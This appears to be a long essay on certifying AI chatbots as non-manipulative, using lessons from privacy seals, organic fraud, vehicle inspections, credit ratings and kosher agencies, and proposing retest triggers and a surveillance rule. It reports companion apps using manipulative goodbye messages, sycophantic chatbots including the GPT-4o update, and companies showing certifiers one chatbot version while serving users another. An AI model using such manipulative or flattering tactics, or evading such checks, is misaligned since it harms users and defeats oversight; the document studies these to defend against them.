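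TRUSTe said it had missed fewer than a tenth of the reviews due. It agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. Edelman found that TRUSTe's fees ran up to $7,999 a year, so skipping reviews could have been profitable even after the penalty. TRUSTe survived the exposure and still operates as TrustArc, whereas in Strausz's model exposure would have put it out of business.

Outsiders could not easily have noticed TRUSTe's missing reviews, because the seal did not show the date of the last one. A mark that expires automatically solves much of this problem. If a certificate disappears from the register after 12 months unless a certifier enters a new result, a company that paid for a review and didn't get one loses its certificate and will complain.

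### More organic grain than the fields could grow

Even regular inspections can miss fraud when the inspector checks only what the company chooses to show. From 2010 to 2017, Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, sold ordinary corn and soybeans as organic. He had organic certification for some of his fields and told buyers that the grain came from those fields. Prosecutors said he sold more than $142 million of grain, most of it fraudulently. Much of it became feed for animals whose meat was also sold as organic. In August 2019, a court sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

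The fraud could be detected by comparing how much the farm sold as organic with how much its certified fields could grow. An inspector who visited only those fields would have found nothing wrong with them. To use invented numbers, a farmer with 1,000 organic acres that yield 120 bushels each can grow 120,000 bushels of organic corn, so he cannot honestly sell 500,000.

The US Department of Agriculture's *Strengthening Organic Enforcement* rule, which businesses have had to follow since March 2024, requires inspectors to compare the amount of organic goods entering a business with the amount leaving it, and to trace some products back to their source. Certifiers must also inspect at least 5% of their clients without warning each year. The rule extends certification to many brokers and traders, and requires a certificate for every shipment of organic imports.

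The same arithmetic could expose an AI company that shows certifiers one chatbot and gives most of its customers another. Suppose the fitness company reports that the certified version of its chatbot held two million conversations last month, but its supplier's bill covers enough text for three million. The company has to explain which version held the other million. Certifiers should check sponsors' payments in a similar way. If the company declares that nobody pays to influence its recommendations, but its accounts show $400,000 from a maker of protein powder, the certifier can next read the conversations about protein powder.

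### Complaints that changed nothing

TRUSTe invited users to report bad behaviour to its "Watchdog", and hundreds did so every month. In TRUSTe's own postings, Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, none of which had led TRUSTe to conclude that a member needed to change its practices, undergo an inspection or lose its seal. TRUSTe disputes this and says that complaints led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued over the sale of 7.2 million people's details. But Edelman notes that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis after complaints in 2004 and cleared it.

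Most complaints to any scheme are probably mistaken or about something else, such as a late refund, but it is still hard to believe that none of the 3,416 was valid.

An AI mark would also have the opposite problem, because users would rarely complain about manipulation they do not notice. A certifier therefore should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that a product is not manipulative, and should use the complaints it does receive to decide what to test. If three people report that the fitness chatbot brought up their past failures when they tried to cancel, the certifier can open 100 accounts, confide similar failures and try to cancel.

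A company's staff often know more than its users. The engineer who wrote the instruction to mention past failures could describe it in one email, so the standard owner should accept confidential reports from staff and pay for a lawyer to advise them. WeMoral notes that no Delve employee came forward by name, but it sells reporting channels, which may bias its explanation.

### Withdrawals that were rare and hard to see

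TRUSTe revoked two seals in its first ten years. It had about 1,200 to 1,550 members for most of that period, so it revoked roughly one seal for every 5,000 years of membership. Some bad members simply stopped being members. When TRUSTe answered the study, it pointed out that Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, a maker of unwanted advertising software, were no longer in the programme. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along.

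A company that expects to fail an investigation can resign the day before the result and tell customers that it outgrew the scheme. The public list should therefore show whether a certificate expired, the standard owner withdrew it, or the company gave it up, and whether the company was under investigation when it did so.

TRUSTe's list also wrongly included FunWebProducts, which installed a toolbar on people's computers along with free smileys and screensavers. TRUSTe said this was a database error and that the site had never held or displayed the seal. Edelman replied that at least some of the wrongly listed sites had stayed on the list for 17 months or longer. Anyone who looked up FunWebProducts while it was listed would have wrongly concluded that it held the seal.

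### Why moderate fines can produce the most fraud

A company may also skip the mark and just promise that its chatbot does not manipulate. Arguedas and Blanco (2014), in *Incentives for Voluntary Practices, Fraud, and Certification*, model a company that can sell an ordinary product honestly, sell a better product without proof, sell the ordinary product as the better one, or pay for a certificate that is always accurate. Buyers cannot tell a true unproven claim from a false one, so what they will pay depends on how often they think such claims are true.

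A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens. Suppose a subscriber would pay $12 a month more for a chatbot that she knew would not manipulate her, and that keeping this promise costs the company $4 a month. If the company lies, it expects to lose f dollars a month per subscriber, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The company knows its own f. The subscriber knows only roughly how high such penalties are. If she thinks that a share α of companies would find lying dearer than honesty, she will pay 12α dollars extra for an unproven promise. Lying is then profitable, and cheaper than keeping the promise, if

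f < 12α and f < 4.

When penalties are known to be trivial, a buyer may think that only 5% of companies keep their promise. She will then pay only 60 cents extra for it, so a company that expects to lose even $1 by lying has no reason to make a false promise. When penalties are moderate, she may think that half of companies are honest and pay $6 extra. A company with an expected penalty of $1 now gains $5 by lying, while one with an expected penalty of $6 keeps its promise and gains $2 after the $4 cost of doing so. When every company would lose more than $4 by lying, none lies, and she can safely pay the full $12 extra.

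Fraud therefore appears in the middle, where buyers trust the promise enough to make lying profitable. The model covers false promises made without a certificate, but a forged or undeserved mark also helps sales only if buyers trust the mark. A new, little-known mark may therefore attract little fraud even if its checks are weak, so a good record in its first two years is weak evidence that the checks work. The surveillance budget should grow with the mark's reputation.

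Arguedas and Blanco also find that more expensive certification can lead to more fraud, because companies that would have bought a certificate make an unproven claim instead. They contrast this with a 2006 model by Hamilton and Zilberman, in which companies can obtain the certificate itself by fraud and a higher price reduces cheating. Both effects could occur in the market for AI products. A standard owner that wants to avoid the first effect should keep its fee low and spend what it has on catching cheats.

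### A product that can change overnight

A washing machine that met the standard in the factory will still meet it in the shop, but a chatbot may change within a week. Its supplier can replace the underlying model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT strikingly sycophantic in April 2025. A marketing manager can add a sentence to its instructions. The company can also start accepting paid placement and tell the chatbot to push sponsors' products, as in the book experiment.

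A product may have several versions at once. If the company is running an experiment, two users of the same fitness app may see different sales pitches on the same evening, and a certifier with one test account could easily miss the worse one.

A full test after every change would solve this, but nobody could afford it, since one test costs $80,000 by the earlier estimate and some apps change every day. Most changes also have nothing to do with influence. If every change required a full test, companies would leave spelling mistakes uncorrected and might leave security holes open too.

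Each retest should match the change that prompts it. This table lists retest triggers that a standard owner could adopt. A short test is 300 covert conversations about the subjects that the change affects.

| What changed | What the company does | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | Gives 30 days' notice | Full test before the new version may carry the mark |
| New advertising, sponsorship or commissions | Gives 30 days' notice and shows the contracts | Full test of sales conversations and inspection of records |
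| New instructions, memory features or training goals | Gives 7 days' notice | Short test within 14 days of release |
| An experiment on some of the users | Registers every version before it starts | Includes each version in the monthly check |
| A supplier's change that the company did not expect | Reports it within 24 hours of finding out | Short test within 7 days, full test within 60 |
| An urgent safety or security repair | Releases it at once and reports it within 24 hours | Short test within 14 days if replies changed |
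| A correction that does not affect replies | Registers it within 7 days | Checks a random sample of such entries |

Companies will be tempted to describe every change as a correction. The certifier could ask the chatbot the same 200 questions every week and compare the answers with the previous week's. The answers will always vary somewhat, but if the share that mention the premium plan jumps from 4% to 15%, someone has made more than a minor correction.

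### A surveillance rule

The triggers depend on companies reporting their changes, so the rest of the rule has to work when companies fail to report. A standard owner could include the following terms in every contract for the mark.

1. **Version register.** The company enters every version in a public register, with its start date, the underlying model, the countries and channels that use it, and a sentence on what changed. It also files a "hash" of the instructions, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single word. The instructions stay private, but the company cannot later pretend that it was using different ones.
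2. **Monthly check.** A certifier holds 100 covert conversations with the product every month, on dates that the company does not know.
3. **Yearly test.** The certifier repeats the full test at an unannounced time within 12 months of the last one. If it does not, the certificate expires and the register shows it as expired.
4. **Reconciliation.** Once a year, the certifier compares the conversations in the logs with the supplier's bills, and the declared sponsors with the company's accounts.
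5. **Complaints.** The certifier answers each complaint within 30 days. Three similar complaints in 90 days lead to a short test.
6. **Suspension.** If a short or full test finds more violations than the standard allows, the company has 48 hours to fix the product or go back to the last version that passed. After that, the standard owner suspends the mark.
7. **Withdrawal.** The mark is lost for at least a year if the company does not pass a new test within 60 days, hides a change that required a test, or falsifies records.
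8. **Public list.** Within two working days, the standard owner publishes every suspension, withdrawal and resignation, with the product's name, the version, the reason and the dates. Entries stay on the list for ten years.

The monthly check is meant to catch large changes. If a product begins to manipulate people in 3% of conversations, a sample of 100 conversations has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of including at least one case. If the judge catches only 80% of cases, the chance of detecting at least one is still about 91%. A yearly test on a predictable date could miss the change, because the company could start using the new sales pitch the day after one test and stop before the next.

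A single violation should lead to a short test, not a penalty. A product with a seemingly harmless violation rate of 0.1% has nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one violation in any given month, and about a 70% chance over a year. Without the test, honest companies would regularly lose the mark through bad luck.

At the prices assumed earlier, 100 automated conversations and 20 new accounts cost $650 a month per product, or $7,800 a year. For the imaginary scheme with 200 products, that is about $1.6 million a year, which would raise the levy from 0.21% of revenue to about 0.23%. Paying people to read the flagged conversations would add a little more.

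The 48-hour deadline is strict because a chatbot with ten million conversations a day and a violation rate of 3% would manipulate people 600,000 times in that period. The deadline is practical because restoring an older version usually takes much less time than writing a new one. If the older version has a security hole, the company should switch off the offending feature instead.

Suspended companies must also lose the logo. The standard owner could host the logo on its own servers and have apps and websites load it from there, so that deleting it once removes it everywhere. A tap on the logo should open the product's entry in the register. A company could still copy the logo, so somebody has to search app stores for logos that do not match an entry.

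### How to tell that nobody is applying the rule

An outsider can check much of this without access to the company. Suppose a subscriber reads on the fitness company's blog that the chatbot got a new model in May. If the register still shows the model from March, either the company failed to report the change or nobody updated the entry. App stores publish the dates of updates, so a journalist could check a hundred products against the register in a day.

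Test dates are equally easy to check. If several products still show the mark 14 months after their last full test, the automatic expiry is not working. If TRUSTe's seals had carried dates, this check would have revealed its missing reviews years before the FTC did.

A public list with no suspensions should arouse suspicion. If 2% of products fail their yearly test, a scheme with 200 products will have about four failures a year, and the chance of a year with none is less than 2%. Each failure leads to a suspension unless the company repairs the product within the 48 hours, so the owner should also publish how many products failed and were repaired in time. It should also publish how many complaints it received and upheld, because an owner that has received thousands and upheld none is probably not reading them.

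Readers can also compare test reports for suspicious overlap, such as the same unusual typing error in two sets of results. Shared paragraphs about methods are normal.

A determined owner could fake the records behind all these signs. Edelman's comparison avoids this weakness because it measures how certified and uncertified products behave, but it needs large numbers, as the BBBOnline result shows. If a scheme has only 30 certified chatbots, counting good and bad products won't reveal much. Researchers could instead hold 300 conversations with each of them and with each of 30 similar uncertified chatbots, then compare how often the two groups use banned tactics. They should choose the uncertified chatbots before seeing any results and treat each chatbot as one observation, since conversations with the same product are not independent evidence.

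## Coping with rival labels and rival certifiers

An AI mark could face two kinds of competition. Several certifiers may test products against the same standard and compete for clients, as garages do when they inspect cars. Or several organisations may each write a standard and promote their own label, as has happened with timber and coffee.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private garages. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Most owners just want their car to pass, and a garage that fails it may lose years of profitable repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to return to a garage the next year if it had failed their car.

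In a study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. That effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Some details suggest that competition caused the leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition made a difference for models from before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but hardly any for newer ones. New garages, which needed customers, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

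The effect is much larger where there was no competition before. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. When a competitor arrived, the existing firm's pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected half as many polluting cars. Fine-particle pollution nearby rose by about 20%.

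Most of the damage came with the second firm, and further competitors added little. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors and many were already lenient. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many inspection stations, they found almost no effect there either.

The same thing could happen to certifiers of AI products. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two certifiers split 200 clients evenly and each client is worth $10,000 a year in profit. If both are strict, each earns $1 million. If one becomes lenient and attracts 60 of the other's clients, it earns $1.4 million after an expected penalty of $200,000, while the strict certifier earns $400,000. If both are lenient, they split the clients evenly and each earns $800,000 after the penalty. Each certifier earns more by being lenient, whatever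 the other does, but both earn less than if both had stayed strict.

A single certifier with all 200 clients would have no rivals to take clients from, though it could still accept bribes or skimp on tests. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend that firms compete for an exclusive contract to serve each area. Alternatively, they suggest assigning drivers to stations and charging them to switch. For an AI mark, random assignment, as in Gujarat, would also prevent certifiers from competing for clients and, unlike a monopoly, would leave other certifiers available to repeat the tests.

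### A third agency enters credit ratings

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings, and politicians hoped that more competition would improve the ratings. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies behaved with more and less competition.

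Where Fitch's market share was higher, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. The ratings were also worse at predicting which companies would default within three years. The table gives Becker and Milbourn's estimates. "Speculative" covers all ratings below investment grade, of which B+ is the most common. BBB is the most common investment-grade rating.

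| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Default risk, speculative compared with investment grade | Default risk, B+ compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| Median | 4.7 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| High (31%) | 2.2 times as high | 1.5 times as high |

The estimates rest on fewer than 200 defaults. Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as elsewhere, which suggests that Fitch had not simply grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict. They think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

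Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. This casts doubt on whether competition raised ratings, though it does not directly address how well those ratings predicted defaults.

The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is and who pays. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition made stock analysts more accurate. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. A chatbot certifier has neither advantage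 if the companies it certifies pay it and manipulation is rarely discovered.

### How kosher certification recovered from fraud

Kosher food in the United States is an encouraging exception. More than 300 agencies certify it. Companies pay the agencies that inspect them and can switch to another agency, yet the certificates appear to be reliable.

This was not always so. In 1888, Rabbi Jacob Joseph came from Vilna to become New York's chief rabbi and reform its kosher meat trade. *Rivalry and Racketeering*, a chapter of Timothy Lytton's history of kosher food, describes how he required a seal on every kosher chicken, for which his backers charged one cent. Angry butchers turned to three rival rabbis. By 1895, another group of butchers was paying Rabbi Joseph's salary, and they dropped him when his rivals offered cheaper supervision. Other rabbis had meanwhile begun to call themselves chief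 rabbi, and one of them said he had got the title from the sign painter.

In 1925, the city's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher was not kosher. Trade and consumer groups put the figure at 50% to 65%, according to an article by Lytton for the Cato Institute. Labels on packaged food were not much more reliable. *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, in the Jewish Review of Books, explains that companies printed a plain "K" without naming the rabbi who had approved the product, and often no rabbi had.

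In *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, Lytton (2014) traces the recovery to kosher certification agencies that put their own symbols on packages. The largest, the Orthodox Union, expanded from 1950 with salaried inspectors, whose pay did not depend on whether a product passed. The symbols let shoppers see who had approved a product and whom to blame if it was not kosher. Competitors copied the approach. Agencies may set their own rules, but most follow common standards.

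Agencies also depend on one another's approvals. An ice cream maker that wants a kosher certificate needs kosher vanilla extract, so its agency has to decide whether to trust the agency that approved the vanilla. If that agency made a mistake, the ice cream won't be kosher either. A vanilla maker that hires a lenient agency may therefore lose customers. In New York, by contrast, a pass from a lenient garage was worth as much to a driver as one from a strict garage.

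The Chicago kosher agency cRc sorts other agencies into those it recommends, those it does not, and those whose products it judges case by case. OK Kosher's *Exclusive Insight* says the agency expects regular, unannounced inspections and may reject certificates from agencies that inspect too rarely.

Some buyers also pay close attention. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and roughly a million of them are religious Jews who eat only kosher food. They call an agency when a product labelled dairy-free lists milk among its ingredients, and they warn friends and fellow congregants about careless agencies. Many inspectors belong to the same communities and regard their work as a religious duty.

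A scandal at one agency damages trust in the others. The five largest agencies control more than 80% of the market and help run a trade association in which agencies share information about careless certifiers. The major agencies publish several alerts a month about their own mistakes or misuse of their symbols.

The evidence that kosher certification is reliable is reassuring but incomplete. The Orthodox Union certifies half a million products a year, investigates about 500 suspicious uses of its symbol and acts on about 50. These are its own figures and exclude anything it failed to notice. New York State inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to food plants between 2005 and 2010 and found four violations. Lytton acknowledges that nobody has an objective measure of kosher standards.

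Factory production helped too. Kosher meat is expensive to produce, so a dishonest butcher could gain a lot by substituting ordinary meat. A factory can spread the cost of an inspection over thousands of packages, so it has less reason to cheat. An AI company can also spread the cost of a test over many users, but it may still have to give up sponsors' commissions on every sale to be honest.

### Rival standards for timber and coffee

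Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify wood from well-managed forests. Its environmental, social and economic member groups each hold a third of the votes. The American timber industry responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which began as a code for members of the industry's trade association, who reported on their own compliance. European forest owners launched another competitor, now called PEFC, in 1999. It endorses national schemes, including SFI, and covers far more forest than the FSC.

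Competition made SFI, the industry's label, stricter. SFI added independent audits, and in 2007 it became a separate organisation with a board divided into three groups, much like the FSC's membership. It had good reason to improve, because environmental groups campaigned against it and pressed retailers such as Home Depot to favour FSC wood. LEED, the rating system for green buildings, also gave credit only for FSC wood until 2016.

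The standards did not fully converge, however. On the American Pacific coast, for example, the FSC for years limited clearings in single-age forests to an average of 40 acres, while SFI allowed clearcuts to average 120 acres. The FSC also made its label easier to use by allowing products that mixed certified wood with other wood that had passed only basic checks. This let more manufacturers take part, but a shopper could then buy an FSC-labelled table made partly of wood from uncertified forests. Greenpeace, an early supporter, left the FSC in 2018.

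The fair trade movement split when Fair Trade USA, the American member of Fairtrade International, left at the end of 2011. Fairtrade International certified coffee only from organisations of small farmers, and Fair Trade USA also wanted to certify coffee from large estates and from small farmers outside cooperatives. It had a serious argument, since hired workers on estates are often poorer than farmers who own land. Critics replied that estates could supply supermarkets more easily and would push out the cooperatives that fair trade was meant to help.

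Fairtrade International kept its rule for coffee and set up a new American branch. Standards diverged, and whether they fell depends on what a shopper thinks fair trade is for. The broader label may do more good if she wants better conditions for farm workers, but it guarantees less than before if she wants to support small farmers. Either way, she now has to find out which of two similarly named seals matches her aim.

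An AI mark could split over similar questions. If a standard owner refuses to certify companion apps that encourage emotional attachment, it might lose members to a new label that certifies such apps. The new label's founders could call it more inclusive, and might sincerely believe that. A trademark would stop them from copying the original logo, but they could still call their products "non-manipulative".

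### The crowd of "AI-free" labels

Labels for work made without AI are already multiplying. SigmaLive's *Global push for human-made certification grows* reports that in March 2026 BBC News counted at least eight initiatives hoping to create a globally recognised label. Some let anyone download a badge, free or for a fee, without any checks. Others, such as aifreecert, use professional auditors and AI-detection software. The British company Books by People audits authors and publishers before it awards its stamp. Faber and Faber prints "Human Written" on some books, but it is unclear how the publisher checks them.

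In a press release, Proudly Human (2026) calls its mark the only global one that verifies human-created work in multiple industries. It checks books at each stage of publication, and its chief executive argues that self-certification is not enough. But a reader who sees its mark beside a free badge cannot tell which one involved an audit. If readers trust both equally, an honest author gains nothing by paying for the audit.

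The labels also certify different things. Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* notes that AI is now built into many everyday software tools. A novelist may write every sentence herself but use AI to check her spelling or transcribe an interview. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni told reporters that AI use is a spectrum, which a simple yes-or-no label does not fit. Consumer researcher Amna Khan of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks competing definitions are confusing buyers and wants a universal one.

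Labels for non-manipulation could become just as confusing. One label might prohibit only false claims about prices, while another might also prohibit flattery and appeals to loneliness. A company with either label could truthfully say that its product had passed a test for manipulation.

### What EU law requires of a label

The EU has faced the same problem with environmental labels. Its Directive 2024/825 bans companies from showing consumers sustainability labels they have awarded themselves. A label must be established by a public authority or based on a proper certification scheme. Member states have had to apply these rules since 27 September 2026.

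The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and other interested groups when developing them, and accept any company that meets them on fair terms. It must be able to suspend or withdraw the label. A third party independent of both the company and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance. TRUSTe, the privacy seal described earlier, would have failed this last requirement because it wrote its own standard and decided which websites met it.

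The directive probably does not cover a mark for non-manipulative AI. It defines a sustainability label as one that promotes environmental or social characteristics. Its examples of social characteristics include working conditions, human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments such as animal welfare. Respect for users' judgment is arguably an ethical commitment too, but the examples mostly concern how companies treat workers, animals and society, while a non-manipulation mark mainly protects the buyer. A "human-made" label is somewhat more likely to be covered if it includes a promise to protect writers' livelihoods. An "AI-free" label that advertises lower energy use would probably be covered, because that is an environmental claim.

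An older EU rule bans companies from displaying any trust mark without the necessary authorisation. It stops a company from copying someone else's logo, but a company that invents a badge can authorise itself to use it. Extending the new rule to labels about how AI products treat people would close that gap. Issuers of free badges would then have to withdraw them or add independent checks.

Such a rule would not stop properly audited labels from competing to be lenient, because it mainly governs how a scheme works, not how strict its criteria are. A label with a sugar limit as generous as Smart Choices' could meet every requirement. The rule would also burden honest people, such as a self-published author who writes without AI but cannot afford an audit.

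### When rivalry would help an AI mark

Competition helps when a lenient certificate is worth less to the company than a strict one. This requires somebody to know which certifier or standard is strict and reject the others. Kosher agencies and religious shoppers do this for food, and LEED did it for timber. Ordinary chatbot subscribers cannot, since they rarely notice manipulation and would have little reason to study certifiers. Large corporate customers could compare certificates, but they may care more about security than about whether a chatbot flatters their staff.

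Researchers, consumer organisations and parents' groups could do some of the work that religious shoppers do in the kosher market. They would need to know which certifier approved each product, so the certifier's name should appear next to the mark and not only in the register. Published repeat-test results would also help them. Journalists could easily report, for example, that 2% of the products one certifier passed had failed a repeat test, compared with 15% of another's.

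AI certifiers do not yet depend on one another as kosher agencies do, but they could come to, because companies build AI products using other companies' tools. Suppose a certified shopping assistant gets its recommendations from another company's price-comparison tool. If that tool secretly favours sponsors, the assistant will steer its users too, and its certifier will have approved a manipulative product. That certifier has good reason to check who certified the tool, and to reject the certificate if the tests were weak. A certifier of an underlying model has less reason to check how apps built on it were certified, because a manipulative app does that certifier little harm.

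Having only a few large certifiers does not ensure that they will be strict. The credit rating agencies were few and had valuable reputations, but they still gave far too many top grades to mortgage securities. Kosher agencies also share a religious mission, which a standard owner cannot create by contract. Until buyers can tell strict AI certifiers from lenient ones, it is safer to have one demanding standard and a few certifiers, without letting companies choose which one assesses them. If a competing standard appears, an independent tester should run both sets of tests on the same 30 chatbots and publish which products pass one and fail the other.

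## Giving companies a reason to seek and keep the mark

Even a strict mark with no lenient rivals will cover few products if companies earn more without it. A company that stops manipulating its users loses the income the manipulation brought in, so the mark has to bring in at least as much through higher prices, extra customers or new contracts.

### What companion apps gain by making it hard to leave

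Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most of them earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model posing as a user held 200 chats on each app and sent a goodbye message after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to that message were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the chatbot would suffer alone, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, sent no manipulative replies. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, focuses on wellness, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons.

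The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with a neutral farewell or one of the same five messages, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

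| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

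The hint kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Participants stayed after the hint out of curiosity, and some replied to the other tactics out of anger. Those who stayed were not enjoying themselves more. Customers may therefore drive clingy chatbots out of the market without a mark, but they will probably tolerate ones that use the hint. A company that wants the mark would have to give up the tactic that works best and annoys people least.

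The extra 82 seconds does not show how much the tactics add to a company's yearly income, though. Participants had one conversation with a chatbot they had never used, and in the records of three chatbots that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye.

### What flattery earns

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Half imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a chatbot's verdict on it, while the other half discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They called it "objective" about as often as the non-sycophantic one, so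 they apparently did not notice the flattery.

These figures probably overstate the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few companies would sell a chatbot like that, and a company could be honest without selling one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) provides a fairer comparison. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The other 45.4% would be plenty of customers for an honest company, if they could find it.

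The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot kept finding it more helpful than others found a neutral one, but they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users are unlikely to blame the chatbot for this, so the company will not lose many customers over it.

Adding more flattery may not help companies, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 200 people discuss policy with it and another 200 use it to improve their emails. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and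 less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, though with about 50 people per version in each study, a small gain could have gone undetected.

Companies therefore seem to have little to gain by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but something to lose by making it less so, as a standard against sycophancy would require. Part of that loss may come from a cold manner, so the standard should leave companies free to make an accurate chatbot as warm as they like. Users disagree about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who thought praise for every idea made its feedback meaningless, and others who valued the support.

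### Two protests about GPT-4o

OpenAI learned in 2025 that customers may object both to a flattering chatbot and to losing one they like. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. On 28 April, amid public criticism, the company began to withdraw it.

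OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode suggests that people may like a flattering answer when they rate it and still object to a product that flatters everybody. This is less encouraging for a mark than it looks, because the flattery was blatant enough to become a public joke. A company that increased flattery a little each month might never have had to withdraw anything. OpenAI's account also does not show whether anyone cancelled a subscription.

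The second protest began in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many people were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. It stayed available to developers until February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

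This does not prove that people wanted the April flattery, because OpenAI had withdrawn that version months earlier. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts. About 30% of those posts concerned people's own experiences with GPT-4o or their views of OpenAI's conduct.

Still, the protest shows why a company might hesitate to make a popular chatbot less manipulative. People who lose a chatbot they love notice at once and complain within hours, while people manipulated by a chatbot usually do not notice. A company that listens to complaints will therefore hear mainly from the first group. A standard owner could reduce the problem by letting applicants phase in changes and keep a chatbot's familiar tone.

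### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising has made the question more urgent. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising and publicized the promise in Super Bowl commercials. Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, and Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose their advertisements in December 2025.

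A product could deserve the mark even if it shows labelled advertisements beside its answers, since these are not manipulative in themselves. But sponsors may pay more for a recommendation inside the answer, where the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues found a large effect. Longer conversations also leave room for more advertisements, which gives the company a reason to make it hard for users to leave.

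Advertising could create demand for the mark too. Users cannot check OpenAI's promise that sponsors do not influence answers, but an independent test could support it. Anthropic's spending suggests that it expects a promise about advertising to attract customers. But Anthropic made its promise without a certifier, and other well-known companies may decide they can do the same.

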